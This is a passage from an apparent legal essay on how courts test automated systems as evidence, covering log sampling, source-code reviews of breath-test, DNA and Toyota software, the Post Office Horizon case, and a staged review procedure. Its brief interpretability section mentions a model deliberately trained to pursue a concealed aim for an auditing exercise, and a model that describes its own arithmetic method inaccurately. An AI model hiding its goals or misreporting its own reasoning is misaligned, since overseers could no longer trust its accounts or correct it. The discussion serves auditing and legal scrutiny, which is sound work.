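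People make labelling mistakes too, and the usual measure of their agreement, the percentage of all records they label the same way, can conceal them. Suppose two reviewers each flag 300 of the 5 million Claude records, but only 150 records are flagged by both. They agree on 99.994 per cent of the records, because almost all of them are obviously irrelevant. A judge should ask instead how often they agree on the records that at least one of them flagged, which here is 150 out of 450, or a third.

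### When American courts accept a sample as proof

A sample good enough for discovery may not prove a claim. The leading American case on this is *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2016. Workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted overtime pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time, so the workers' expert timed 744 examples on video and calculated an average for each department. Tyson argued that the workers' times varied too much for an average to prove what it owed each of them.

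The Court allowed the workers to use the sample because a worker suing alone could have relied on the same average, since the employees did similar work under the same policy and Tyson had not kept records of the exact time. The Court said that the use of a sample depends on how reliable it is and what the party wants to prove, and it did not approve samples in general.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the Supreme Court set a limit on the use of samples. An appeals court had suggested trying a sample of the women's discrimination claims and applying the success rate and average award to the rest. The Supreme Court rejected this as "Trial by Formula" because Wal-Mart had the right to defend its decision about each woman. The Court was also unpersuaded by about 120 employees' accounts of discrimination, roughly one for every 12,500 women in the class. These accounts were chosen examples of decisions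 by many different managers.

The test in *Tyson* is useful for AI cases because it depends on what one person could prove with the sample. Each publisher could use a random sample to prove the rate at which Claude supplied lyrics, since that rate is the same whichever publisher is suing, but not to prove that Claude copied a particular song. Three hundred hits might all come from a few dozen famous songs and leave most of the 500 in the lawsuit with none, so the publishers also needed the search by title.

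A patient in *Lokken* couldn't win just by showing that 40 per cent of UnitedHealth's denials were wrong. The families would have a better argument if a sample showed that staff followed nH Predict in nearly every case. Any one patient could use that evidence of a common practice to argue that the program had probably determined the outcome of her case too.

*Tyson* may also help claimants when the developer has deleted its logs, but probably not much. The Court relied on a rule for employers who break a legal duty to record working hours. Chatbot developers often have no comparable duty to keep logs until they can foresee a lawsuit. If a developer deleted its logs lawfully, a claimant who offers a sample in their place would have to persuade the judge without that rule.

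## Examining how the system is built

A sample can show that ChatGPT copied news articles in 24 of 20 million conversations, but not why it did so or whether OpenAI built it as described. To answer those questions, an expert has to examine the system itself. Courts have nearly twenty years' experience with such examinations of ordinary software, mainly in breath-test machines, DNA programs and cars. The reviewers in those cases nearly always found faults, but it was much harder to establish whether a fault had changed the disputed result.

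### How a reviewer works

The reviewer first needs the exact version of the system that produced the disputed result, with its settings and data files. Identifying that version can be difficult even for simple machines. New Jersey's breath-test printouts, for example, did not show the software version until the state's highest court required it.

The next step is to build the program from its code and run it on the disputed inputs. If the answer differs from the one in evidence, the reviewer has the wrong version or settings, or has already found a problem. Getting old software to run can take a lot of work. To test FST, the New York DNA program mentioned earlier, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues had to set up a database and write their own scripts to automate the tests, as they describe in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*. The laboratory had produced its test data only on paper,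 so defence lawyers had scanned it and typed in part of it.

The reviewer then compares the code with the descriptions of the program in the manual, the published method and any official approval. The reviewer should be able to trace each requirement in those documents to the code that carries it out. Code that matches no requirement deserves particular attention, because it may be unknown to anyone outside the developer.

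The reviewer can concentrate on the riskiest parts of the program, which are usually the calculation of the disputed figure, the handling of unusual inputs, and any recent changes. When something looks wrong, the reviewer designs a test to trigger it. The reviewer then corrects the suspected fault, runs the disputed inputs again, and checks whether the answer changes. This last step is needed to show the court that the program was wrong about the defendant and not just badly written.

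### The Alcotest: one fault that could change a result

Twenty New Jersey drivers challenged the Alcotest, a breath-test machine made by Draeger. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), a retired judge acting as special master held four months of hearings without the source code, because Draeger refused to disclose it. He found the machine generally reliable. Draeger then joined the case, and in April 2007 the court sent it back so that the drivers could have the code examined.

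The court wanted one independent software firm to do the work. The two sides couldn't agree on a firm, and the special master said he wasn't well equipped to choose one, so each side hired its own at its own expense. The firms reached different conclusions, which led to ten more days of testimony. This stage took a little over six months, even though the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* order had limited it to whether two versions of the software could "reliably analyze, record and report" breath tests.

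The drivers' expert reported thousands of programming errors. The court considered four issues in detail and found that only one could produce a wrong report. The Alcotest takes two readings from each breath sample, one with infrared light and one with a fuel cell. It normally needs two samples, but takes a third if the first two disagree too much. The programmer had reserved space for only four readings, so when a third sample brought the total to six, the software corrupted the second fuel-cell reading. If that was the lowest valid reading, the machine reported the next lowest.

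Suppose the second sample gives readings of 0.084 and 0.079, the third gives 0.083 and 0.081, and the first is too different to count. The machine should report the lowest reading without its third decimal place, which is 0.07 and below the legal limit of 0.08. If the 0.079 is left out, the machine reports 0.08, which makes the driver guilty.

Draeger's own expert found this fault. The printout still showed all six readings correctly, so the court could order prosecutors to recalculate the results instead of throwing them out. The court estimated that about 5 per cent of drivers might ordinarily need a third sample. The state had made third samples rarer by doubling the permitted difference between the first two. The court also rejected that change and excluded any result outside the original limit. The wider limit, which could be understood without programming knowledge, may have affected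 more drivers than the programming error did.

Both firms missed another feature, which Draeger's programmer revealed near the end of his testimony. Fuel cells read too low as they age, so the software could raise the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. The court accepted this adjustment as sound science, although it undercut Draeger's claim that the two measurements were independent. The court reasoned that a fundamental defect would have shown up when the machine measured solutions of known strength. That is a good argument about ordinary results, but such tests could easily miss a fault that appears only with a third sample.

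The court allowed Alcotest results as evidence on condition that the state corrected the software and also recalibrated the machines every six months. By then, the sentences of many first offenders had been on hold for more than two years.

### The Intoxilyzer: when the defence's own reviewer finds no problem

Minnesota's dispute over the Intoxilyzer 5000EN took six years, according to *Breath Tests* (Denning, 2013). In 2006, a driver asked for the device's code, which filled 1,113 printed pages. One judge heard the challenges together in December 2010.

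The drivers hired Computer Forensic Services to analyse the source code. The firm concluded that the machines gave valid measurements and worked as designed, according to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *In Re: Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012). The drivers used other experts instead. One had spent six and a half hours viewing the code in Kentucky and had run his own experiments, for example on interference from mobile phones. The judge found the experiments so poorly documented that he compared a video of them to a home movie.

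Another expert testified that the margin of error was about 10 per cent, so a reading of 0.080 could mean anything from 0.072 to 0.088. This was probably the most important criticism in the case for a driver close to the limit, but the judge held that it was outside the dispute about the code.

The reviewers did confirm one significant fault, in one version of the software. When a person blew very hard, the software raised the minimum amount of breath from 1.1 litres to about 1.8. It could then label an adequate sample "deficient", and the police could charge the driver with refusing the test. State laboratory staff had been questioning the manufacturer about this since 2006. The judge ruled that prosecutors could not use a "deficient" report without other evidence that the driver was responsible. He allowed the numerical results and barred drivers from using the alleged code defects to challenge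 those results at their own trials. The state's highest court upheld his rulings in 2012, with three justices dissenting.

### FST: an undisclosed change to a DNA program

New York City's crime laboratory used its DNA analysis program, FST, in about 1,350 cases and refused for years to let defence experts see the code. ProPublica reported that the state committee that recommended the program in 2010 had not seen the code either. In June 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence in *United States v. Johnson*, a case about two guns found in a Bronx apartment. FST had calculated that the DNA found on one gun was 156 times more likely if it included Kevin Johnson's than if it did not. For the other gun, the figure was 66 million.

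Nathaniel Adams, the defence's software expert, found that FST dropped some data without alerting the user. Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before a hearing on whether to admit it, according to Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*. Johnson later pleaded guilty and received 28 months in prison, so the court never decided whether the fault had affected his results.

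The laboratory had found a mathematical problem soon after it began using FST in 2011. It took the program offline, rewrote parts of it, and ran what it called a "performance check". But it did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state's oversight commission, according to Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017). Caproni made the code public in October 2017, which let university researchers with a grant measure the effect of the hidden function.

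FST compares DNA at up to 15 locations, calculates a likelihood ratio for each, and multiplies the ratios. The hidden function removed a location if the frequencies of the DNA variants found there added up to at least 97 per cent in any of four population groups. Removing a location can help or hurt a defendant. Suppose the full calculation gives a ratio of 50, which the laboratory called "moderate" support for the prosecution. Removing a location with a ratio of 0.2, which favours the defendant, raises the total to 250, or "strong" support, while removing one with a ratio of 5 lowers the total to 10.

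Matthews and colleagues ran FST with the function on and off, on 439 DNA mixtures from the laboratory's own validation study. The function removed data from 104 of them, or 23.7 per cent. In 1,245 comparisons with people whose DNA was in the mixtures, it changed the verbal label, such as "moderate" or "strong", only 36 times.

They also compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them. In those 28,000 comparisons, the function turned five correct exclusions into false inclusions and four false inclusions into correct exclusions. The paper's tables show 23 false inclusions with the function on and 23 with it off, although its text emphasises that the function skewed results against innocent people. *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (2020), which tested a near copy of FST, also found effects in both directions. Dropping a location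 usually favoured people with rare variants and often hurt people with common ones.

The laboratory was wrong to treat the change as too minor to disclose, since the change affected almost a quarter of the laboratory's own test mixtures. But the audit doesn't show that FST's results were generally wrong. A defendant who wants to know whether the function hurt his case has to have his sample run with and without it.

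### STRmix is a different program

New York replaced FST with STRmix in January 2017, and accounts sometimes mix the two programs' faults together. The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* describes FST's flaw and then reports that bugs in STRmix affected 60 cases in Australia. Several briefs in *Pickett* made similar claims.

In a published correction, STRmix (2021) said that the Queensland laboratory had reissued statements in 24 of those cases before the courts heard them, and that the changes were minor. It counted 14 faults in released versions of the program and said none had affected a conviction. Users or staff found three of the faults by noticing odd results and the other eleven by recalculating intermediate steps separately.

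The company has an interest in this account, but part of it is unfavorable to the company. Outside experts had inspected the code three times without finding any fault that affected performance, and STRmix now says that some faults were present at the time. A code reviewer's failure to find faults is therefore weak evidence that a program has none.

### Toyota: the same software and two conclusions

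After complaints that Toyota cars had accelerated on their own, Congress asked for a study of their electronics. NASA engineers spent ten months on it and analysed more than 280,000 lines of code. They found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous acceleration, according to a government statement carried by Quality Digest. NASA's failure to find a cause did not justify Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood's claim, quoted by the U.S. Department of Transportation, that "there is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

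In 2011, Toyota agreed to let the lawyers suing it over sudden acceleration review its code, which it said would put the allegations behind it (Los Angeles Times, *Toyota agrees to reveal computer code in sudden-acceleration cases*, 2011). In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration*, Barr (2013) says he led seven engineers in the review from January 2012. According to slides from the Barr Group (2013), they worked in a secure room in Maryland for about 18 months and built on NASA's analysis.

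They reported problems that NASA had missed, partly because it had relied on incorrect information. According to another set of Barr Group slides, NASA had been told that the main chip's memory could detect and correct errors, when it could not. NASA also understood that the program used less than half of a memory area called the stack, but Barr's team found that the stack could overflow and corrupt other data. These are the paid experts' accounts, but they suggest that a reviewer should check a developer's description of the hardware as carefully as the code.

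*Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013) reports that the jury in *Bookout v. Toyota*, about a fatal crash in Oklahoma, was the first to hear extensive expert testimony on Toyota's code. The experts could show that a memory error might disable part of the software and leave the throttle open, but not that this had happened in the car that crashed. The plaintiffs needed other evidence for that. Koopman (2014), who testified for them, points to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while the driver was braking. The jury found against Toyota in October 2013.

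According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), jurors also heard that the software had thousands of global variables, which many parts of a program can change. The drivers' expert in *Chun* had made a similar criticism, but that court dismissed the general complaints about programming style as theoretical. Such criticisms are a reasonable basis for examining the software more closely, but they don't show that a particular result was wrong.

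The Toyota review was probably expensive. If seven engineers each spent a quarter of their working time on it for 18 months, they worked about 5,250 hours in total. At $475 an hour, the rate 3M's expert charged, their time would have cost almost $2.5 million. Several hundred lawsuits made similar claims about Toyota's cars, so many plaintiffs could benefit from the work.

| Review | Time | Did a fault change results? | Legal effect |
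|---|---|---|---|
| Alcotest | About six months for the code | One could, but only after a third breath sample | Results allowed after checks and recalculation |
| Intoxilyzer | Six years for the whole dispute | Yes, for some "deficient" samples, but not for numerical readings | Numbers allowed, "deficient" reports restricted |
| FST | First outside review in 2016, and later university tests | Yes, in tests on known samples, in both directions | Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence in *Johnson* |
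| Toyota (NASA) | Ten months | NASA found none that could cause the acceleration | Government found no electronic cause |
| Toyota (plaintiffs) | About 18 months | Experts showed that one could | Verdict against Toyota in *Bookout* |

### Would TrueAllele take eight and a half years to read?

TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code. The Markup reported that Perlin, its inventor, estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to get through it, and that defence lawyers dispute this. His arithmetic is right, since the reading would take 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of 2,000 hours each, but the assumptions behind it are questionable.

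Perlin's rate of ten lines an hour is very slow. At that rate, NASA's review of Toyota's code would have taken one person 14 years. Programmers who formally inspect code often aim for something like 150 lines an hour, which would reduce the total for TrueAllele to about 1,130 hours. Ten might be realistic for a few pages of difficult mathematics, but much of a large program handles things like menus, files and printing. If a twentieth of TrueAllele's code affects the likelihood ratio, a reviewer could read those 8,500 lines in 850 hours even at Perlin's rate. Several people can also share the work.

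The defence in another TrueAllele case also used a weak number. Two computer scientists estimated that software has about six flaws per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean around 1,000 flaws in TrueAllele. It may well have flaws, but an estimate of their number doesn't show how many could change a result. The expert in *Chun* alleged thousands of flaws, and the court found one that could.

### What AI tools change

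AI has made reading code much faster. A program of 170,000 lines is roughly two million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. A current model can read that in hours, for far less than an expert's fee. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks examining the Firefox browser, which is far larger than TrueAllele, and helped report 112 bugs. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, classed 22 of them as security vulnerabilities. An estimate of how long a person would take to read the code is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse access.

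An expert must still check what the tool finds. Suppose it flags 400 possible faults in a DNA program and each takes two hours to investigate. Investigating them all would take 800 hours, nearly as long as reading the important code at Perlin's speed. If the expert first sets aside everything that can't affect the likelihood ratio and 40 remain, the checking takes 80 hours plus the time spent sorting.

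Firefox was also a favourable test because a tool can automatically confirm the many security bugs that make a program crash. FST didn't crash when it dropped a location. A tool could have flagged that the 97 per cent rule was missing from the published method, but only if the reviewer had supplied that method and asked for a comparison. A geneticist would still have had to judge whether the rule was justified.

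Protective orders need updating as well. If an order bans internet access in the inspection room, an expert can't send the code to a commercial chatbot. The court could allow a model that runs entirely on the secured computer and require a record of every prompt.

An expert witness still has to explain and defend the finding. Testimony that merely reports that an AI tool flagged line 4,210 as wrong should carry no weight in court. The expert should be able to explain what the line does, show an input that makes it fail, and give the result with and without the correction. The other side can then repeat the test without having to trust the expert or the AI tool.

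### Why code says little about a neural network

In FST, a programmer had written the 97 per cent rule into the code, where Adams could find it. A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, so two models can run on identical code and respond very differently. A person couldn't read through the weights instead, since reading a trillion of them at one per second would take almost 32,000 years.

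The ordinary code around the model is still worth reviewing. If a company says its filter blocks copied lyrics, an engineer can check whether the filter runs on every answer, what it compares the answers with, and what happens when it fails. Cen and colleagues point out that legally important differences often lie in details such as data processing and thresholds. For example, an employer's software might use a neural network to score applicants and then one line of ordinary code to reject everyone who scores below 70.

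### What weights and training records can show

A reviewer with the weights should first confirm that they belong to the disputed model. The developer can calculate a digital fingerprint of the files when it preserves them, and the reviewer can check that the files still match it. The reviewer can then replay a conversation from the logs and calculate how probable the disputed answer was.

Suppose a log shows that a chatbot produced a complete verse. If the model gives that verse a probability of 40 per cent after the same conversation, the weights can account for the answer. If the probability is one in a billion, something is probably missing from the reconstruction. The chatbot may have copied the verse from a web page it retrieved, or the reviewer may have the wrong version of the model. This test is one of the easiest to defend in court because it doesn't rely on a theory of how the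 network works.

Training records can help explain how the model learned the verse. Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If one checkpoint is extremely unlikely to produce the verse and the next is likely to, the reviewer can look at what the model trained on in between. The developer may also have records of how often the verse appeared in the training data, which matters because models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated many times.

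The clearest test would be to retrain the model without the disputed text, but for a leading model that would usually cost too much. A reviewer could retrain a much smaller model instead, but larger models tend to memorise more, so the result might not apply to the larger one.

Records of the later stages of training, when the developer shapes how the model responds to users, can show which answers the developer rewarded. If the developer told the people rating answers to prefer complete lyrics, those instructions would be strong evidence of what it wanted, but they would not prove that the instructions caused a particular answer.

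### Can an expert explain a single answer?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. One method, probing, tests whether those calculations contain certain information, such as an applicant's age. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not have used it.

The expert can learn more by changing the part of the calculation that seems to represent age, leaving everything else alone, and seeing whether the score changes. If it does, and similar changes to unrelated parts have no effect, the expert has good evidence that this part influenced the score. But the same part may also represent something else, such as years of experience, which an employer may be entitled to consider. The expert also can't rule out that age affected the score through another part of the calculation.

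Researchers have also traced the main steps behind individual answers. When Anthropic did this with one of its models in 2025, it reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and even those explanations were partial. In one example, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit separately. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. A lawyer who asks a chatbot why it gave an answer may therefore get a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it produced the answer.

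A judge applying *Daubert* would also want to know how often such explanations are wrong. This is hard to measure because usually nobody knows the true explanation. Researchers can get around this by giving a model a hidden behaviour and seeing whether others can find it. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to investigate. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

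That exercise supports giving experts deeper access, but it involved only four teams and one model, too few to establish an error rate. It also tested whether experts could find a general tendency, which is easier to check than the cause of one answer. Before an expert explains a disputed answer, a court could have the other side plant known causes in several copies of the model and see how many the expert identifies.

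## Choosing between a sample and a full review

Few parties can afford both a very large sample and a full review of a system's design, so a judge has to decide how much of each the case needs. In *Bates v Post Office*, a dispute about accounting software called Horizon, the English High Court had to choose between two experts' approaches. One expert worked from records of particular faults, while the other estimated how often faults could have affected the accounts. Neither drew a random sample or read the whole program, but their disagreement shows the problem with relying on averages alone.

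### Two experts on Horizon

The claimants were more than 500 current and former subpostmasters, who run local post offices under contract. Horizon, which Fujitsu built and operated, calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If a branch had less, its subpostmaster had to make up the difference. The claimants blamed Horizon for the shortfalls, and the Post Office blamed their carelessness or dishonesty. The main question in Mr Justice Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) was whether faults in Horizon could cause shortfalls. Fraser left the cause of each claimant's losses for later trials.

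The claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, started with Fujitsu's records. Its Known Error Log described faults and how support staff should handle them, and its incident records, called PEAKs, showed how staff had investigated individual problems. Coyne and his team examined about 7,500 of these documents, almost ten times as many as the Post Office's expert did. *Supplemental expert report of Jason Coyne* (Coyne, 2019) also analysed logs from Fujitsu staff with special access to the system.

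The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, worked from the top down. In *Expert Report of Dr Robert Worden* (2018), he described 18 kinds of safeguard, such as storing data in more than one place, and used some of the 8,390 entries in the error log to judge how well the safeguards worked. He concluded that Horizon was very unlikely to cause significant shortfalls, and then calculated the probability.

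### The 50,000 bugs

Worden estimated that the Post Office had an average of 13,560 branches over 19 years, or about 3.1 million monthly accounts. He imagined a fault that had occurred 16 times and cost a branch about £1,000 each time. The claimants' branches handled 37 per cent as many transactions as the average branch, so he reduced their risk in proportion. The chance of the fault affecting one claimant's branch in one month was about 16 in 8 million, or two in a million. Horizon would need 50,000 different faults of this kind to have a one in ten chance of causing such a shortfall in that branch and month (50,000 × 16 ÷ 8,000,000 = 0.1), and the experts had found only a handful.

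The arithmetic is right, but it gives the chance of a fault in a randomly chosen branch and month. The claimants complained about months when money had apparently gone missing. Fraser rejected the calculation largely because the claimants were not a random group of subpostmasters. The mathematician Jeremy Dawson, in *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, compares the calculation to arguing that a murder defendant is probably innocent because the homicide rate is only one per 100,000 people a year.

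An example with invented numbers shows the size of the mistake. Suppose that 5,000 of 3 million monthly accounts have an unexplained shortfall, and that Horizon caused 1,000 of these while human error or theft caused the rest. Horizon then caused a shortfall in one of every 3,000 accounts, but one in five of the unexplained shortfalls. A court deciding a subpostmaster's claim should start from the one-in-five figure and then look at the evidence about that branch.

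Worden replied in cross-examination that the claimants had selected themselves long after their losses, so their decision to sue could not have caused Horizon to go wrong. Dawson answers that information can change a probability without causing anything. If two tossed coins lie covered on a table, the chance that both are heads is one in four. If someone uncovers the first and finds a head, the chance becomes one in two, although looking at the coin did not change how it landed.

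Worden also assumed that faults affected branches at random. The Dalmellington bug appears to have affected only branches that also ran an outreach service, and it went undiscovered for about five years. *Second joint statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden* lists 112 occurrences at 88 branches. Spread evenly over 13,560 branches and 60 months, those occurrences give each branch a risk of about one in 7,300 per month. At the 88 branches, the monthly risk was about one in 47. The risk across all outreach branches would be lower than that, because these 88 are the ones where the fault occurred, but the network average is still a poor estimate of an outreach branch's risk.

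Some of Fraser's other objections went too far. He thought Worden's theory must be wrong because faults had affected some branches, but a fault can be very unlikely in any one account and still occur many times across 3 million. He also said he would have refused permission for evidence from a statistician. A better-designed sample could have helped at the later trials. For example, the experts could have picked 200 disputed shortfalls at random and traced each one through the full transaction records. If they had found that Horizon caused 60 of them, they could have concluded that it probably caused between 24 and 36 per cent of all the disputed shortfalls.

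### What the judge accepted, and what it cost

Fraser preferred Coyne's evidence. He found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times, and that the versions used from 2000 to 2017 carried a material risk of this. He accepted the experts' agreement that the version in use in 2019 was relatively robust, and credited Worden with discovering some faults himself.

The two experts had agreed there was strong evidence of between 12 and 29 faults causing lasting discrepancies. In the witness box, Coyne changed the upper figure to 13, then 21 and finally 22, but Fraser accepted his explanation that he had miscounted under pressure. The exact number mattered less than it would have in a dispute about rates, because even Worden's 12 faults were enough to show that Horizon could cause shortfalls.

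Fraser preferred Coyne partly for reasons other than method. A former Fujitsu employee, Richard Roll, had testified that staff could change a branch's data without the subpostmaster knowing. Worden accepted Fujitsu's denial, and did not change his opinion after Fujitsu's witnesses conceded that Roll was right. He also counted corrections made later by Post Office staff as safeguards within Horizon, although the agreed definition covered only the computer system. The claimants' lawyers suggested that this reasoning would make the lawsuit itself a safeguard. A careful statistician could have avoided these mistakes, so the judgment is stronger evidence against Worden's analysis than against statistics in general.

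The trial took 21 listed hearing days between March and July 2019, seven of them for cross-examining the two experts. The Post Office tried and failed to have Fraser removed from the case, which delayed the experts' evidence by several weeks. He gave judgment in December, 21 months after the parties had settled the list of questions. By mid-2019, the two sides had spent more than £25 million on the litigation, including an earlier trial about the subpostmasters' contracts. The claimants' specified losses came to about £18 million. The parties settled before the court reached the individual claims.

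Coyne had once worked on a much smaller Horizon dispute, about a single branch in Cleveleys. He recalls in EWI's interview *a spotlight on the post office horizon scandal* that the Post Office couldn't provide the evidence he asked for about that branch, and that the case settled out of court. A narrow request was enough for that case, but every other subpostmaster still had to start again.

### How many tests it takes to find a fault

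If a fault affects one case in 50,000, a random sample of 10,000 cases has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one example (1 − 0.99998¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). By the rule of three, the tester needs about 150,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

Reviewers also have to recognise the fault. The Post Office's lawyer argued that the Dalmellington bug looked exactly like human error to an outside observer. If reviewers recognise only half the faulty cases they see, they need to review 300,000 cases instead of 150,000.

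Testers need far fewer cases to find a fault when they know which conditions produce it. Suppose one case in 1,000 meets a certain condition, and a fault affects half of those cases and no others. The fault then affects one case in 2,000 overall, so random testing needs about 6,000 cases for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. A tester who knows the condition can create ten cases that meet it and have a 99.9 per cent chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.5¹⁰). The third breath sample that exposed the Alcotest's programming error was such a condition.

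A tester who knows the design can therefore choose where to sample. The tester can use error records, recent changes and code to find conditions to try, and the first guess doesn't have to be right. Ten tests for each of 20 suspicious conditions make 200 tests, far fewer than 6,000. But if the condition that causes the fault is not among the 20, the system may pass all 200.

Knowing the condition also reduces the number of cases an expert must check to estimate a rate. Suppose a developer has 10 million logged cases and software can identify the 10,000 that meet the condition. An expert checks a random 400 of those and finds the fault in 200. The expert can then estimate that the whole log contains about 5,000 faulty cases, with a relative margin of error of about 10 per cent. Sampling from the whole log would require about 770,000 cases for the same precision. The estimate from 400 cases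 assumes that the fault does not occur in the remaining records, so the expert should also check a random sample of those.

Sampling helps most when each case takes a long time to check. An expert can run 6,000 prompts through a chatbot and have software search the answers for known lyrics with little effort. But if doctors need half an hour to review each refused insurance claim, 6,000 claims take 3,000 hours.

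### A staged procedure

Fraser's approach to Horizon's records offers a model for deciding when to examine the full record. The Post Office usually investigated discrepancies with summary data, although Fujitsu also kept a full record of what subpostmasters had typed. Fujitsu charged the Post Office for each request to see that record beyond an annual allowance, apparently hundreds of pounds a time. Fraser accepted that summary data was good enough for many routine corrections, which exceeded 100,000 in many years. But he thought the Post Office should consult the full record when a subpostmaster disputed what had happened, and without doubt when the dispute involved criminal proceedings.

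In 2012, for example, summary data indicated that a subpostmaster in Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 telephone bill payment. He paid the Post Office the money but denied reversing the payment, and brought in a forensic accountant. The full record showed that he had not reversed it.

A court could examine an AI system in three stages. In the first, the developer hands over its manuals, error records, change history and test results, and an expert checks a small random sample of real cases. If 300 cases contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1 per cent. In the second, the expert runs targeted tests, including some with the claimant's own inputs. Each side names conditions that it thinks might cause problems, and the expert tests each one at least ten times.

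The third stage is a limited review of the code or weights, and it begins only if the earlier results meet a trigger that the judge set in advance. These would be reasonable triggers for an ordinary civil case:

| Trigger | What the expert can then examine |
|---|---|
| The expert can't reproduce the disputed result with the recorded version, inputs and settings | The code that produces that result, and any differences between versions |
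| At least two of ten tests of one condition fail, and the developer can't show why | The component that handles that condition |
| The system behaves differently from its description, for instance when a lyrics filter lets lyrics through | The component and its design records |
| An error record describes a fault in the disputed version that could explain the claimant's result | The fault, the correction and related incidents |
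| A chatbot repeatedly produces a disputed text with web search turned off, and the developer denies that the model memorised it | The probability that the weights give the text, and the relevant training records |

The first trigger needs adjusting for chatbots, because their answers to the same prompt vary. The expert could run the prompt 1,000 times under the original conditions and treat the disputed answer as unexplained if nothing close to it appears.

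Requiring two failures in the same condition prevents many needless reviews. Suppose both sides accept that a system makes harmless random mistakes in 1 per cent of cases. Over 20 conditions with ten tests each, the chance of at least one failure is 87 per cent, so a rule that required only one failure would usually lead to a review. The chance that at least one condition produces two or more failures is only about 8 per cent. If a condition fails once, the expert can run more tests of it.

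The judge's order should limit the review to the component and version that the trigger concerns, and cap its hours. The judge can extend the review if the expert finds a reason to look further. Suppose the first two stages take 75 hours and a full review takes 300. If a quarter of disputes go on to a full review, the average is 150 hours per dispute. Going straight to a full review would take less time on average only if more than three-quarters of disputes needed one.

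### Adjusting the triggers to the stakes

In a criminal case, one confirmed failure that could have affected the defendant's result should be enough to start the third stage. If the system's output is the main evidence of guilt, as the DNA result was in *Chubbs*, a judge could reasonably order a limited review even without a confirmed failure. The prosecution should also have to produce the error records without waiting for a precise request. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and subpostmasters on trial had no practical way to find that evidence in Fujitsu's files.

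In serious injury cases, the dangerous fault is often too rare to reproduce. If a car's software fails once in 100 million hours of driving, testers need about 300 million hours for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure. Successful road tests are therefore weak evidence for the manufacturer. Physical evidence that the driver's conduct doesn't explain, such as the skid marks in *Bookout v. Toyota*, should be enough on its own to justify a full review, and the damages can often warrant the expense.

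A claim for £76.09 is too small to justify even the first stage as described. The company should have to check its full record of the disputed transaction or give up the claim. In the Horizon cases, a single extra request to Fujitsu might have cost the Post Office more than it was trying to recover, which gave it a reason not to look. Many complaints about the same symptom can justify a wider review, even if each concerns a small sum.

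### When one method is enough

A sample alone works best when the dispute is about how often something happens, the logs are complete, and reviewers can easily recognise the result. One example is the general rate at which people asked Claude for lyrics, which code would not have helped to measure. Unlike targeted tests, a sample can reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for. The developer also doesn't have to disclose its code, and another expert can repeat the count.

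A full review alone makes most sense when the program is short or the question is whether the developer built it as described. Idaho's formula for care budgets had so few parts that reading it was easier than designing tests. A full review may also be the only realistic way to find an extremely rare but dangerous fault. Now that AI tools have made reading code less work, judges can set a lower threshold for ordering a full review of code than of model weights.

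### Where the stages fail

The staged approach depends heavily on the documents in the first stage, and the developer controls them. In 2017, the Post Office told the court that the Known Error Log was irrelevant, relying on what Fujitsu had said about it. Its lawyers nevertheless suggested letting Coyne inspect the log, and he found references to the PEAKs in it. The Post Office disclosed more than 218,000 PEAKs two weeks before the experts' first reports were due. After the trial, it disclosed about 5,000 more log entries, including earlier versions that Fujitsu had said no longer existed. If the court had accepted Fujitsu's description of the log, the first stage might have produced no reason to continue.

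A judge can reduce this risk by requiring a sworn list of every system in which the developer records faults and letting the expert browse those records instead of requesting documents by name. The expert should also recheck a random sample of the incidents that staff blamed on users. Fraser found that Fujitsu regularly recorded user error as a catch-all explanation, so a search for incidents labelled as software faults would have missed important evidence.

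Stages can also cause delay, because the parties may argue at each stage about whether the results meet a trigger. A neutral expert could decide this quickly, subject to the judge's review. From the outset, the developer should preserve everything needed for the third stage.

The procedure will still miss some faults. A sample of 300 cases has only a 0.6 per cent chance of including one affected by a fault that occurs once in 50,000 cases, and targeted tests won't find the fault if nobody suspects the condition that causes it. The judge may then end the examination after the second stage, before the fault is found. The judge should therefore state in the order that the result is provisional and let either side ask to reopen the review if a new error record or a similar complaint comes to light.

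## Deciding when the system's behaviour cannot be established

A judge has to decide the case even when the logs are gone, the model gives a different answer each time, and the experts still disagree after testing. If the evidence in a civil case leaves the two accounts equally likely, the claimant loses because the claimant has the burden of proof. In a criminal case, the same doubt about a crucial piece of evidence should lead to an acquittal.

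Courts and legislatures have other rules for uncertain evidence. A judge can exclude a system's output or admit it with a warning. The law can presume that the system worked, or that it was defective, until someone proves otherwise. A judge can also let the jury assume that evidence a party withheld was unfavourable to that party, or stop an organisation from relying on a system that nobody can check. These rules determine who bears the consequences if the court is wrong, but they can't establish what the system did.

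### Excluding the output or warning about it

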